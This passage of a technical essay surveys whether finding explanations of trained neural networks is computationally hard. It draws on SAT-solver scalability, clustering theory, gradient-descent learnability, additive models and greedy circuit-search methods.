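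*Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on 766 families of formulas from hardware verification. The formulas in each family check one design for errors over 1 step of operation, then 2, and so on up to 100. Solving time grew linearly in 333 families, polynomially but faster than linearly in 268, and exponentially in 148, with 17 left unclassified.

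Proofdoors could explain the split between the linear and exponential families. In the linear families, the solver usually built small proofdoors as it ran, while in the exponential families the sampled proofdoors grew exponentially. When Zhang and colleagues scrambled formulas from the linear families, the proofdoors became larger and the solver slowed down. Treewidth couldn't explain the split, because algorithms that exploit it should scale linearly on all of these families. Neither could community structure, which was equally strong in the linear and exponential families.

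This history undermines a simple version of each argument about networks. SAT solvers worked for decades before anyone had a good account of why, so the lack of a known structure in trained networks doesn't show that searches must fail. But almost a fifth of these industrial families scaled exponentially, so an instance isn't easy just because it comes from practice. The result for community structure also gives reason to doubt that modularity alone will make networks easy to explain.

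Anyone can quickly check a solution found by a SAT solver, so users knew that the solver worked even when they didn't know why. But there is no such quick check that a circuit is the smallest.

### Whether clustering is hard only when it doesn't matter

Clustering means dividing data into groups of similar items. A common version, k-means, divides the data into k groups, each with a centre, so as to minimise the total squared distance from the points to their centres. Most such objectives are NP-hard to optimise, but people routinely cluster data.

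Daniely, Linial and Saks (2012) argued in *Clustering is difficult only when it does not matter* that the hard cases are unimportant, because there is little point in looking for the best clusters in data that has no good ones. They called a clustering good if every group contains at least a fraction α of the data and every point's average distance from any other group is at least γ times its average distance from its own. For example, the points 0, 1, 10 and 11 on a line form two groups with γ = 19, because the point 1 has an average distance of 0.5 from its own group (counting itself) and 9.5 from the other.

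For any fixed α above 0 and γ above 1, they gave a polynomial-time algorithm that finds all such clusterings. The algorithm takes a small random sample and tries every way of splitting it into groups. For each split, it assigns each remaining point to the group that is closest on average. If a good clustering exists, one of the splits agrees with it and recovers nearly all of it.

The running time becomes impractically long when the groups can be very small. For that case Daniely and colleagues used a related definition, in which points outside a group must be at least γ times as far from it, on average, as its members are. Dividing the data into such groups takes polynomial time if γ is above 3, but is NP-hard at γ = 2.5. So even in a theory designed to show that clustering is easy, a modest change in how well the groups are separated can make the problem NP-hard.

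In *Clustering is Easy When ... What?*, Ben-David (2015) examined several other conditions that researchers had proved sufficient for efficient clustering. He asked whether realistic data would satisfy them, whether they guaranteed an efficient algorithm, whether they could be tested efficiently, and whether they explained the success of commonly used algorithms. Most of the guarantees held only for extreme data. One result required the distance between the two closest cluster centres to be at least 200 times the average distance from a point to its own centre.

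The conditions are also hard to test for, because they refer to the optimal clustering, which is NP-hard to find. In a longer survey, *Computational Feasibility of Clustering under Clusterability Assumptions* (2015), Ben-David concluded that the thesis was "still far from being formally substantiated".

He didn't conclude that it was false. He believed that much practical data has meaningful clusters that aren't too hard to find, and that researchers hadn't yet found the right condition. He also suspected that the formal problem was often the wrong one. For example, someone looking for duplicate patient records across several hospitals doesn't know the number of groups in advance or need to optimise any particular objective.

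The same could be true of circuits, since a researcher may be happy with one that isn't the smallest. But "easy or pointless" doesn't apply to circuits in general, because the 57-unit circuit hidden in a clique network is hard to find and would be well worth having.

### What a good case for easiness would include

Roughgarden, in *Beyond Worst-Case Analysis*, describes the standard for this kind of work: identify properties of realistic inputs, then prove guarantees for inputs that have them. Ben-David's last point adds that the guarantee should be about something people want. Applied to networks, this gives a test with three parts:

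1. Someone has measured the property in trained networks.
2. The property yields an efficient algorithm for finding explanations.
3. The explanations answer the question that was asked.

Properties that meet only some of these conditions are easy to find. The easy subfamily of vertex-cover networks has an efficient algorithm, but that is relevant to trained networks only if they have a similar property. Showing that trained networks have short explanations would be a discovery about description length, but it wouldn't provide a way to find those explanations. The fast algorithm for quasi-minimal circuits works on every network, trained or not, but it doesn't help identify which units are superfluous.

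The SAT experiments suggest measuring the property where searches fail as well as where they succeed. Someone who looked only at the linear families would have found strong community structure and might have concluded that it made the solver fast. But requiring an efficient way to measure the property in every network would be too strict. Singh and colleagues prove that deciding whether a formula has a proofdoor of a given size is NP-hard, and Zhang and colleagues still learned a lot by sampling.

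### Reading failures and successes

If a team spends months on a network and can't explain it, there may be no short explanation to find. For example, when a network has memorised the results of 1,000 coin tosses, no explanation that reproduces all of them can be much shorter than the list, so a better search won't help.

Or a short explanation may exist but be hard to find. In a small enough network, researchers can check whether one exists by trying every circuit. In a larger network, they can build in a short circuit and see whether the search recovers it. If it doesn't, that search fails on that network, but this doesn't show that the problem is hard. Hardness concerns how the required computation grows with network size, so researchers would need to test a series of increasingly large networks, like the series of formulas in the SAT experiments.

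The team may also be describing the network in the wrong terms. Suppose one neuron computes a + b and another computes a − b, where a and b are features. Each neuron responds to both features, but their sum is 2a, which depends on only one. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, complain that researchers often choose their level of description arbitrarily. For example, some look for meaning in single neurons when the relevant features may be directions, which are combinations of many neurons' activity. A search over neurons could then fail even though the network has a short explanation in terms of directions.

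Finally, the team may not have tried hard enough. This is probably a common explanation, since a few people working for a few months is not much effort by the standards of other sciences. It becomes less likely if many teams try different methods and get no further.

Successes are ambiguous too, because the network may belong to a family that is easy to explain, as optimists hope, or the team may have been lucky in its choice of network. Someone who picked five of the 766 hardware families at random would have about a one in three chance of missing all the exponential ones. Interpretability researchers also don't pick at random. Vilas and colleagues note that studies which build up explanations from a network's smallest parts tend to start with small problems in small networks that existing tools can easily interpret.

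The team may also have answered a weaker question than the one it set out to answer. Vilas and colleagues observe that many studies locate the components that affect a behaviour and treat this as an explanation of the mechanism, without working out what those components do. Their example is research on how GPT models recall facts. Researchers had located factual information in the middle layers, but a later study found that knowing a fact's location didn't mean one could edit it effectively there.

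## Whether gradient descent rules out hard networks

Gradient descent can reach a hard-to-explain network exactly, and in a polynomial number of steps, if someone chooses the data and architecture for that purpose. This weakens the case for setting the hardness theorems aside, which assumes that training avoids such networks. The assumption is a natural one because people chose the weights in the hardness proofs by hand.

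### Training a network to recognise vertex covers

The following construction adapts the earlier vertex-cover network, which has one hidden unit for each edge of a graph and outputs 1 exactly when the features set to 1 touch every edge. In the new version, the architecture doesn't depend on the graph, and the network has to learn the edges from examples. This construction doesn't come from a paper, so each step is worth checking.

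There are n yes-or-no features, one for each vertex. The hidden layer has a unit for every pair of vertices u and v, whether or not an edge joins them. It computes

h_uv = max(0, 1 − x_u − x_v),

which is 1 if both features are 0, and 0 otherwise. These units are frozen. The output unit computes

f(x) = b + Σ a_uv h_uv(x),

and the network answers 1 if f(x) is zero or more. Training changes only the bias b and the output weights a_uv, which all start at 0. The output weights may not be positive, so any weight that rises above 0 in a step goes straight back to 0 (a procedure called projected gradient descent). The loss is the logistic loss, which is log(1 + e^(−f)) for an example with label 1 and log(1 + e^f) for one with label 0, added up over these examples:

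- the all-ones input, with label 1
- for each pair of vertices, the input where only those two features are 0, with label 0 if an edge joins them and label 1 if not

On the all-ones input, every hidden unit outputs 0, so f = b. On the input for a pair u and v, only that pair's unit is active, because every other pair includes a feature that is still 1. So f = b + a_uv, and each output weight affects only one example.

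If no edge joins u and v, the label is 1 and the loss falls as the weight a_uv rises. Every step raises it and the constraint returns it to 0, so the weight stays at 0 throughout training.

If an edge does join them, the label is 0, and every step lowers the weight. The edge weights start equal and receive equal updates, so they always have the same value, −c.

Some examples push the bias up and others push it down, and in a graph with many edges it may fall at first. But the total loss is a convex function of the trained weights, so it has no false minima, and setting c = 2b and making b large brings it arbitrarily close to 0. With small enough steps, projected gradient descent therefore drives the loss towards 0, and standard bounds for convex functions keep the number of steps polynomial in n. A single wrong answer adds at least log 2, or about 0.69, to the loss. Once the total loss is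 below that, every answer is right, so b is positive and b − c is negative.

For any input, let k be the number of edges with both ends at 0. Then f = b − ck. If k is 0, f is b and the network outputs 1. If k is 1 or more, f is at most b − c and the network outputs 0. So the network correctly identifies whether each of the 2ⁿ inputs is a vertex cover, after training on only 1 + n(n − 1)/2 of them.

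The cycle of five vertices gives 11 examples. With a step size of 0.2, the first step gives b = 0.1 and edge weights of −0.1, and the second gives b = 0.17 and edge weights of −0.2. After these two steps, f = 0.17 − 0.2k, which classifies all 32 inputs correctly. The smallest sufficient reason for the all-ones input has three features, as it did in the hand-built network.

Writing out the examples and training the network both take polynomial time, so finding smallest sufficient reasons is also NP-hard for networks trained this way.

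However, the example is weak evidence about the networks that people train in practice. Its labels encode a graph, its hidden layer already contains the right units, and it depends on the sign constraint. Without that constraint, the weights for pairs with no edge would rise as well. Two steps on the five-vertex cycle would still fit all 11 examples, but the network would output 1 on the all-zeros input, which covers no edges.

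### The function and the weights

A sufficient reason depends only on the function a network computes, so two networks that give the same output on every input have the same sufficient reasons, however different their weights are.

Someone could replace the frozen layer, the starting weights or the optimizer with more natural ones. Finding smallest sufficient reasons in the resulting networks would still be NP-hard, as long as training takes polynomial time and ends with exactly the vertex-cover function for every graph.

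Circuits, by contrast, are made of a network's parts, so they depend on its weights. In the trained vertex-cover network, they are easy to find. No hidden unit is active on the all-ones input, so the output unit and its bias alone form a faithful local circuit. A global circuit must include every edge's hidden unit, because switching one off changes the answer on that edge's training example. It can omit the other hidden units because their output weights are 0. Anyone can therefore read the smallest global circuit off the weights, although Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding one is Σ2p-complete for networks in general.

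A network can be trained so that nobody has to search for its circuit. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (Ghoukasian and Kratsios, 2026) describes a method that first infers a circuit of AND, OR and XOR gates from examples and then compiles it into a ReLU network. In each round, the method picks the few inputs with the most influence on the remaining errors, fits a small logical formula to them, and combines it with the circuit so far. This isn't ordinary gradient descent, and conventionally trained networks were more accurate in some of the paper's tests. Some questions also remain hard when the circuit is known. For example, the formula "for every edge, u or v" is easy to read, but finding its smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard.

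### Starting weights that imitate other algorithms

The vertex-cover example uses a frozen layer and a special dataset. A much more general result, for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), comes from choosing the starting weights. SGD updates the weights after each example or small batch instead of averaging the gradient over all the data.

Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved that if some polynomial-time algorithm learns a class of functions from examples, then SGD can train a polynomial-size network, with suitable starting weights, to almost the same accuracy in polynomially many steps. The starting weights don't depend on which function in the class is the target. They set the network up to emulate the other algorithm, with some of the weights serving as memory that SGD's updates write to. The result also holds with a small amount of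 noise in the updates.

Nobody trains networks this way, and Abbe and Sandon see no obvious practical reason to do so. They argue that one can't prove limits on deep learning without further constraints. Likewise, any claim that gradient descent avoids hard networks needs a condition on the starting weights, the architecture or the data, because training by SGD alone rules out very little.

### Why parities are hard to learn

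There are limits under those conditions, and the standard example is parity. The function outputs whether an odd number of the input bits in a secret set are 1, and a network has to learn it from examples of inputs and answers.

Abbe and Sandon show that gradient descent on the full data, with a tiny amount of noise, fails to learn the parity of a secret set of input bits from any starting weights. For large n, a polynomial-size network trained for fewer than 2^(n/10) steps can't beat guessing by more than 2^(−n/10), given bounds on the step size and the gradients. This is because different parities are uncorrelated, so predicting one correctly doesn't help predict another. The averaged gradient measures whether a small change in the network would bring it closer to the target, but for almost every secret set this signal is too weak to detect through the noise.

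*The subset parity learning problem much more than you wanted*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares learning parities by gradient descent to hunting for treasure with a box that answers "warmer" or "colder". The box gives the correct answer with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and a random one otherwise. The post wrongly applies the result to every polynomial-size network trained by SGD. From a contrived initialization, SGD can learn parities by updating on one example at a time. The result applies to methods that use only noisy averages over the data, which theorists call statistical-query methods.

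If the secret set contains only k of the n inputs, finding it takes fewer queries, but still many. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) gives a lower bound on the order of nᵏ noisy queries, though about k log n examples contain enough information to identify the set. With n = 100 and k = 4, the bound is on the order of 100 million queries, while a few dozen examples contain enough information. If the examples are free of errors, the secret set can be found in polynomial time by treating each example as an equation and solving the system with linear algebra.

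### Learning in small leaps

Gradient descent does much better when it can learn a function a piece at a time. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, made this precise with a quantity called the leap. They write a function of +1 or −1 inputs as a sum of products of those inputs, and order the products so that new inputs enter as gradually as possible. The leap is the largest number of new inputs that any one product adds in that order.

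For example,

z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄

has a leap of 1, because each product adds one new input. The last product alone, z₁z₂z₃z₄, is a parity and has a leap of 4. Both functions depend on the same four inputs, hidden among d inputs in total. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that SGD on fresh examples needs about d steps for functions with a leap of 1 or 2, and about d^(L−1) steps for a larger leap L, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 100 inputs, that is on the order of 100 steps for the sum and a million for the product. Adding z₁z₂ to the product as a stepping stone would bring its leap down to 2.

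They proved a version of this for a class of functions with normally distributed inputs, using networks with one hidden layer and a modified form of SGD. The conjecture covers ordinary, randomly initialised networks and excludes the emulating kind. In an experiment with 100 inputs, 14 of them relevant, the loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped each time the network began using the next group of inputs.

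It is tempting to conclude that whatever a network can learn in small steps, a person can explain in small steps. Is that true?

### Easy to learn and easy to explain

Parities show that a function can be hard to learn but trivial to explain. Once a network computes a parity, flipping each input bit in turn reveals the secret set, because only the bits in that set change the output. That set is the smallest sufficient reason for every input, since the output can still change if any bit in the set is left free.

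The vertex-cover function is a counterexample in the other direction, because it has a leap of 1 but finding its smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard. Its leap is 1 because turning a feature on can only push the output towards 1, so every feature that matters is correlated with the output by itself. Each such feature therefore appears alone in the sum of products, and no features have to be learned as a group.

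The theory of leaps doesn't guarantee that SGD would learn this function for large graphs, because it assumes that the number of relevant inputs stays fixed as the total grows. A large graph has many relevant vertices, and their individual correlations can become extremely weak. But the same assumption makes the functions in the theory easy to explain. If only 14 inputs matter and we know which ones, we can check every possible reason by brute force with 3¹⁴ runs, or about 4.8 million. This works as well for a leap of 14 as for a leap of 1, because the number of runs depends only on how many inputs matter.

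A simple target doesn't ensure that the trained network's own function is equally simple. In these theorems, a network has learned a function when its average error is small. It may still be wrong on rare inputs, and its output there may depend on features that are irrelevant to the target. A sufficient reason has to hold on every input, so it must account for those mistakes too.

### Simplicity bias

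Gradient descent often learns simple solutions before complicated ones, a tendency known as simplicity bias. This is probably the most popular candidate for the structure that trained networks share, but researchers mean several things by "simple".

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) calls a solution simple if a network with few units could compute it. If two hidden units have identical weights, gradient descent updates them identically and they stay identical, so a wide network can behave like a narrow one. Training that starts from small weights can pass near a series of saddle points, where the loss is almost flat but not at its minimum. Each time training leaves a saddle point, the network begins to act as if it had one or a few more units. The number and length of these stages depend on the data and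 the starting weights.

This could help with finding circuits. If a network's 1,000 hidden units fell into five groups of copies, one could treat each group as a single part and try all 32 combinations. But simplicity bias can't reduce the number of groups below the number needed to fit the data, and the hardness results describe how the amount of computation grows with the number of parts.

It is also unclear how far the bias extends. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) proved in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* that the best direction for leaving the first saddle is biased towards low rank, meaning that one pattern tends to dominate the weights in each deeper layer. This result covers only the beginning of training. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) calls the behaviour over a whole training run an open problem, especially in deeper networks.

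The choice of optimizer matters too. In deep linear networks, ordinary gradient descent learns the components of a task one by one, strongest first. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) reports a result by Vasudeva and colleagues that spectral gradient descent, an idealised relative of the newer optimizer Muon, learns them all at the same speed. An explanation method that relied on the strongest components being learned first might therefore stop working if a developer changed optimizers.

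Other researchers equate simplicity with description length. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that keeping a network's weights small already strongly favours functions that short programs can compute. Random weights may favour such functions even before training. In a study discussed in *Solomonoff induction* (2026), Mingard and colleagues found that ReLU networks with randomly drawn weights are biased towards Boolean functions with short descriptions. *Solomonoff induction* accepts that networks have such biases, but doubts that this one represents any universal standard of simplicity.

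Someone still has to find the short description, and like the readable formula for vertex covers, it may leave the question unanswered.

One measure of description length comes closer to an explanation. Mingard and colleagues also proved an equivalence between the complexity of certain two-layer networks, whose weights take only three values, and the complexity of the formulas that express the same function as an OR of ANDs. The journal's network follows a rule of this form. It rejects papers that are too long and in small print, or that are weakly motivated and cite nothing from the journal. Whichever AND is true of a rejected paper is a sufficient reason for the rejection, though not necessarily the smallest. So a short formula of this kind would be very useful, but the equivalence doesn't provide a quick way to extract one from the weights.

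Theories of why networks generalise (do well on new data) have a similar gap. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that classical learning theory has a proof connecting its notion of simplicity to generalisation, while the newer accounts, which measure the simplicity of individual models, have no such proof. There is even less reason to assume that simplicity is related to how much computation it takes to find an explanation.

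### Hierarchies and scales

Perhaps the structure comes from the data instead. A picture of a car contains wheels and windows, which contain curves and edges, and a network might learn these features in layers that a person could analyze one at a time.

*Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, 2026) proves that SGD, applied one layer at a time, efficiently learns functions with this kind of hierarchy. The training data must include labels for the intermediate features as well as the final answer, and each label must be a simple function of simpler ones, but the algorithm doesn't need to know which labels belong to which level. Daniely suggests that the internet contains a huge number of such labels, which might help explain the success of large language models. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and Lee, 2026)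 proves that deep convolutional networks can learn a family of artificial hierarchical grammars from inputs paired only with their final labels, under mild conditions that let each layer get a clean signal from those labels.

These results are encouraging about learning, but the first gives a reason to doubt that whatever can be learned is easy to explain. Daniely shows that every polynomial-size circuit is learnable with a suitable set of intermediate labels. This includes circuits that test for vertex covers, and others whose smallest sufficient reasons are even harder to find. It also includes cryptographic functions, which are probably intractable to learn from inputs and final answers alone.

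The intermediate labels could still make a network much easier to understand. Someone who already has labels for "wheel" and "window" can look for units that track them, and may accept an explanation in those terms. But neither theorem proves that the trained network represents each feature in a separate, identifiable part.

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to look for such a hierarchy without knowing the labels in advance. The proposal develops an earlier idea of Vaintrob's, a co-author, called scale separation. It borrows from renormalisation, a set of methods physicists use to replace a detailed description of a system with a coarser one that predicts the same large-scale behaviour.

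The procedure would start with a network's features, a behaviour to preserve and an acceptable error. It would then discard fine detail step by step, and return a smaller set of features with a bound on how much the discarded ones could affect the behaviour. Ideally, changing only the discarded features would never alter the behaviour by more than the chosen error. That guarantee would be useful even if the remaining set wasn't the smallest possible.

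The claim that trained networks permit this is a conjecture. Greenspan and colleagues point to some signs of it, such as directions in a network's activity that hardly vary and gaps between the strong and weak components of what it has learned. By the three-part test from the SAT and clustering disputes, this evidence partially measures a property but comes without an algorithm that provably exploits it. The trained vertex-cover network would be a poor candidate. Its edge units all have the same weight and each one decides the answer on some input, so there is no fine detail left to discard once the units with zero weight are removed.

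Greenspan and colleagues acknowledge that the programme could fail. The right scale has to be found largely by experiment, and guarantees that hold in idealised models may weaken in real ones. They also warn about what physicists call a "dangerously irrelevant" feature, which shrinks at every step of the simplification but still has a decisive effect on the large-scale behaviour.

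## Structure that makes the search easy, and searches run on trained networks

Some restrictions on how a network's parts connect make its smallest sufficient reasons provably easier to find. A designer imposes these restrictions before training, so they hold whatever gradient descent does to the weights. Ordinary trained networks have no such guarantee, and the only way to learn how hard they are to explain is to run searches on them.

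### Networks that add up one-feature functions

A neural additive model consists of many small networks, each of which takes a single input feature. The model adds up their outputs and a constant, and outputs 1 if the total is zero or more. A lender's model might have one small network for income and another for the age of the applicant's oldest account. Each network's output can depend on its own feature in complicated ways, but not on any other feature.

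Suppose an applicant's total is 3, so the model approves the loan. There are four features, and changing each one alone could lower the total by at most 3, 1, 1 and 1 respectively. The features don't interact, so the drops add up, and a set of features is a sufficient reason if the drops of all the other features add up to 3 or less. The first feature alone is therefore a sufficient reason. But a method that discards features one at a time might discard the first feature first. That already allows a drop of 3, so the method has to keep the other three features. Both sets are irreducible, but the second is three times as large.

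Ranking the features by their drops avoids this mistake, just as sorting does for perceptrons. Measuring the drops is the hard part, because income can take a continuous range of values and a small network's output could have a narrow dip that a few test values would miss. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) uses a verifier, a program that can prove statements such as "this network's output stays above 2 for every income in this range". Each answer halves the interval that contains the lowest output. The search can stop when the intervals for different features no longer overlap, which settles the ranking. A second binary search then finds how many of the top-ranked features the explanation needs. With 1,000 features, this takes about ten queries to the full model.

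Telling apart two drops that are almost equal takes more queries. But the total is at most linear in the number of bits needed to write down the model, whereas standard methods for general networks can need exponentially many queries.

On a breast cancer dataset, the explanations had 4.0 features on average and took 36 seconds to find. A greedy method that tried to discard features in a fixed order took 635 seconds and kept 16.6. On a dataset of credit applications, the new method's explanations were also shorter (5.6 features against 15.6) but took about twice as long to find. Bassan and colleagues also tried replacing each verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced test values. This was far quicker, but on two credit datasets only 31% and 25% of the resulting explanations were sufficient.

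A small number of queries doesn't guarantee a fast algorithm, because each query can be hard. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) proves that smallest sufficient reasons can be found in polynomial time if each feature has a fixed number of possible values, since an algorithm can try every value. If the features are continuous, or are whole numbers with many digits, even checking a proposed reason is coNP-hard. A 300-bit number has 2³⁰⁰ possible values, and a network whose only input is this number can extract its bits and treat them as 300 separate features.

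The additive structure also doesn't help with every question. Even if all the features are 0 or 1, it is coNP-complete to decide whether a feature is redundant, meaning that it never affects the output. For example, suppose a model has whole-number weights and outputs 1 when the weights of the active features add up to at least 101. A feature with a weight of 1 affects the output only when the weights of the other active features add up to exactly 100. Deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total is the subset sum problem, which is NP-complete.

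### Letting features interact

Additive models tend to be less accurate than networks that can combine features. One compromise is to add up functions of small groups of features, such as pairs or triples. The order of the model is the size of its largest group.

*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* has a small example of what goes wrong. A model has three yes-or-no features and adds up two functions, f(x₁, x₂) and g(x₂, x₃). The input is (1, 0, 1), and the relevant values are:

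| x₂ | f(1, x₂) | g(x₂, 1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

Features 1 and 3 are a sufficient reason, because the total is 1 whichever value x₂ takes. But if we minimize each function separately, which works in a model without interactions, we get −2 for each, because we let x₂ be 0 in one function and 1 in the other. The sum, −4, wrongly suggests that the output can flip.

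One response is to accept this pessimism. The paper calls a set of features strongly sufficient if it passes the test even when each function can choose its own value for a shared feature. A strongly sufficient set is always sufficient, and an algorithm can find the smallest one in a linear number of rounds of queries. The price is that it may be larger than necessary. On a diabetes dataset with eight features, the smallest strongly sufficient sets averaged 0.82 features, compared with 0.62 for the true smallest reasons. (Both averages are below 1 because the test allowed only small changes to the input, and many predictions survived those changes with no features fixed.)

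The paper's main theorem is that, without this relaxation, finding the smallest sufficient reason is Σ2p-hard for models of some constant order, which is as hard as for unrestricted networks. The proof as worded is flawed because it reduces from a problem about formulas with at most a constant number of variables, which brute force can solve quickly. But the theorem can be proved another way, which shows that groups of three features are enough to make the problem this hard.

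The reduction starts from a Σ2p-complete problem: deciding whether there is a choice of x₁, …, xₙ such that, for every choice of y₁, …, yₘ, at least one condition on a list holds. All the variables are yes-or-no, and each condition is an AND of at most three variables or their negations. The corresponding additive model has two features, pᵢ and qᵢ, for each xᵢ, and one feature for each y. Each condition becomes a function that is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not, with pᵢ replacing xᵢ and qᵢ replacing the negation of xᵢ. The model adds up these functions, subtracts 1/2, and subtracts a large penalty for every pair in which pᵢ and qᵢ are both 0.

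The question is now whether the input where every feature is 1 has a sufficient reason with at most n features. (If the model outputs 0 on this input, no condition can hold when every y is true, so the answer to the original question is no.) The reason has to include pᵢ or qᵢ for every i, since otherwise both could become 0 and the penalty would flip the output. That takes all n features, so the reason contains one feature from each pair and leaves every y free. Including pᵢ corresponds to making xᵢ true, and including qᵢ to making it false. The worst case is when the other feature in each pair becomes 0, because setting it to 1 can only make more conditions hold. The output therefore stays at 1 for every choice of the y features exactly when the chosen x values make the answer to the original question yes.

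The groups in this construction can overlap so much that they link nearly all the features. The problem becomes easier again if the overlaps are limited. Suppose we merge groups that share a feature until no two groups overlap. In the three-feature example, f and g merge into one function, which gives the correct total of 1 in both cases. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* proves that if each merged group has at most a constant number of features, a linear number of rounds of queries is enough to find the true smallest sufficient reason.

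The constant greatly affects running time in practice, because the algorithm checks every subset of each merged group. On a bike rental dataset, an explanation took 243 seconds on average for models with merged groups of up to four features, and 914 seconds for those with groups of up to five. With groups of up to six, only 31.8% of cases finished within an hour.

Building a model from a few simple parts doesn't always make it easy to explain. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) studies models that take a vote among simpler ones. Several kinds of explanation stay easy to compute with a small number of decision trees, because the trees can be combined into one of manageable size, but two linear models are enough to make them hard. If one linear model votes yes when a sum is at least 100, and another votes yes when the same sum is at most 100, they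 agree on yes only when the sum is exactly 100, so checking whether they ever do means solving subset sum.

### Structure that training might leave behind

These results meet two parts of the test for a good argument that finding explanations is easy, because they connect a property of the network to an efficient algorithm that answers the intended question. But the property comes from the architecture, since a network without connections between features is additive even with random weights. The theorems therefore don't show that gradient descent produces a similar property in an ordinary network.

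*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* comes closer in one experiment. It trained ordinary networks on two medical datasets, used an existing method to detect which features interacted, and then fitted a new additive model with only those interactions. The merged groups had three or four features, out of eight in one dataset and 13 in the other, and the algorithm explained every test case.

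This is some evidence that interactions in trained networks can be sparse. However, the explanations describe the new models, which were less accurate than the originals (72.7% against 75.3% on one dataset, and 83.6% against 86.9% on the other), possibly because they left out some interactions. Both datasets are also small tables of medical data, and there is no particular reason to expect an image classifier or a language model to have interactions among only three or four inputs at a time.

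Another kind of structure concerns the directions in a network's activity. Suppose a layer's activity is a list of 1,000 numbers, and the network represents each feature as a direction in that space. At any moment a few features are active, and the layer's activity is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by a strength. The search problem is to find which features are active, given the activity and a dictionary of all the directions.

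This problem is called sparse coding. Finding the fewest directions that combine to give a particular activity is NP-hard in general, but it is easy if the directions are nearly orthogonal (at right angles to one another). Let μ be the largest overlap between any two directions, measured by the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between them, and let k be the number of active features. If

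k < (1 + 1/μ)/2,

a simple greedy method always finds the right features. It picks the direction that overlaps most with the activity, subtracts everything that the directions picked so far can account for, and repeats.

To see why this works, suppose the strongest active feature has a strength of size c. Its direction overlaps with the activity by at least c − (k − 1)μc, because each of the other active features can cancel at most μc. An inactive direction overlaps by at most kμc. So the method picks an active feature as long as 1 − (k − 1)μ > kμ, which rearranges to the condition above. The remainder after the subtraction is still a combination of the same k directions, so the argument applies again at every step, and the method finishes after k steps.

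The features of trained networks probably don't meet this condition in its strict form. Among 10,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, some pair must overlap by at least 0.03, so the guarantee covers at most 17 active features at a time. The limit depends entirely on the closest pair. If a single pair has an overlap of 0.5 (an angle of 60 degrees), the guarantee covers only one active feature. Networks tend to give related concepts similar directions, so close pairs are likely.

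The overlaps are also hard to measure, because nobody has the true dictionary. Researchers estimate it with tools such as sparse autoencoders, and the estimated directions may not be the ones the network uses. Greedy methods often work far beyond what the guarantee covers, much as SAT solvers worked before anyone could explain why. But even a correct list of active features wouldn't show which parts of the network computed them.

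### Removing components one at a time

Hadad and colleagues searched for circuits in trained networks without assuming any special structure. Their simplest algorithm starts with the whole network and goes through the components in a fixed order, beginning near the output. It removes each component if the rest is still faithful. A more thorough version repeats this until a full pass removes nothing. They compared these algorithms with the binary search that Adolfi and colleagues proposed for quasi-minimal circuits, which need only one component known to be essential.

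| Method | Tests for n components | Tests for n = 72 | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | about log₂ n | 7 | quasi-minimal |
| One greedy pass | n | 72 | passes through a quasi-minimal circuit |
| Repeated passes | up to n(n + 1)/2 | 2,628 | locally minimal |
| Trying every circuit | 2ⁿ | 5 × 10²¹ | smallest |

A locally minimal circuit can still be far larger than necessary. Suppose a network takes an input x between 0 and 1. One hidden unit passes x to the output, and the other 2,000 form pairs in which one unit adds x to the output and the other subtracts it. Removing any single unit changes the output, so the greedy algorithm keeps all 2,001 hidden units, even with repeated passes, although the unit that passes x along would be enough by itself.

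Removing a second component can repair the damage done by removing the first. This can't happen if the test of faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. A single greedy pass is then guaranteed to find an irreducible circuit. The pass keeps a component only if removing it would break the circuit at that point. Later steps only remove other components, which can't repair the break. Removing the kept component from the final circuit, alone or with others, must therefore still break it.

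The usual test, which sets removed components to zero, isn't monotonic, as the cancelling pairs show. Hadad and colleagues prove that a stricter test is monotonic under certain conditions. The stricter test lets the removed components take any values they would take on a range of inputs, and the circuit has to match the network for all of them. The range must include the inputs the circuit is meant to explain. Also, if we take some components' values from one input and the rest from another, a single input must produce the whole combination.

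Taken literally, that last condition fails in any layered network unless the values in the later layers never change, because the values in one layer determine the values in the next. If we take the first layer's values from a picture of a 3 and the second layer's from a picture of an 8, we can't expect some third picture to produce both. A test may be monotonic even when the condition fails, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this for the networks in the experiments.

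### Blocking sets

Monotonicity also gives a way to look for the smallest faithful circuit without trying every circuit. Call a group of components a blocking set if removing it from the full network makes the network unfaithful. A circuit is faithful exactly when it contains at least one component from every blocking set. If a faithful circuit contained no component from some blocking set, we could add every other component outside that set, and by monotonicity the result would still be faithful, which contradicts the definition of a blocking set. Conversely, if a circuit is unfaithful, the components outside it form a blocking set, and the circuit contains none of them.

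The smallest faithful circuit is therefore a minimum hitting set, the smallest set that includes at least one member of every blocking set. The vertex-cover networks have the same structure for input features. Freeing both ends of an edge can flip the output, so each edge is a blocking set of two features, and the smallest sufficient reason is the smallest set of features that touches every edge.

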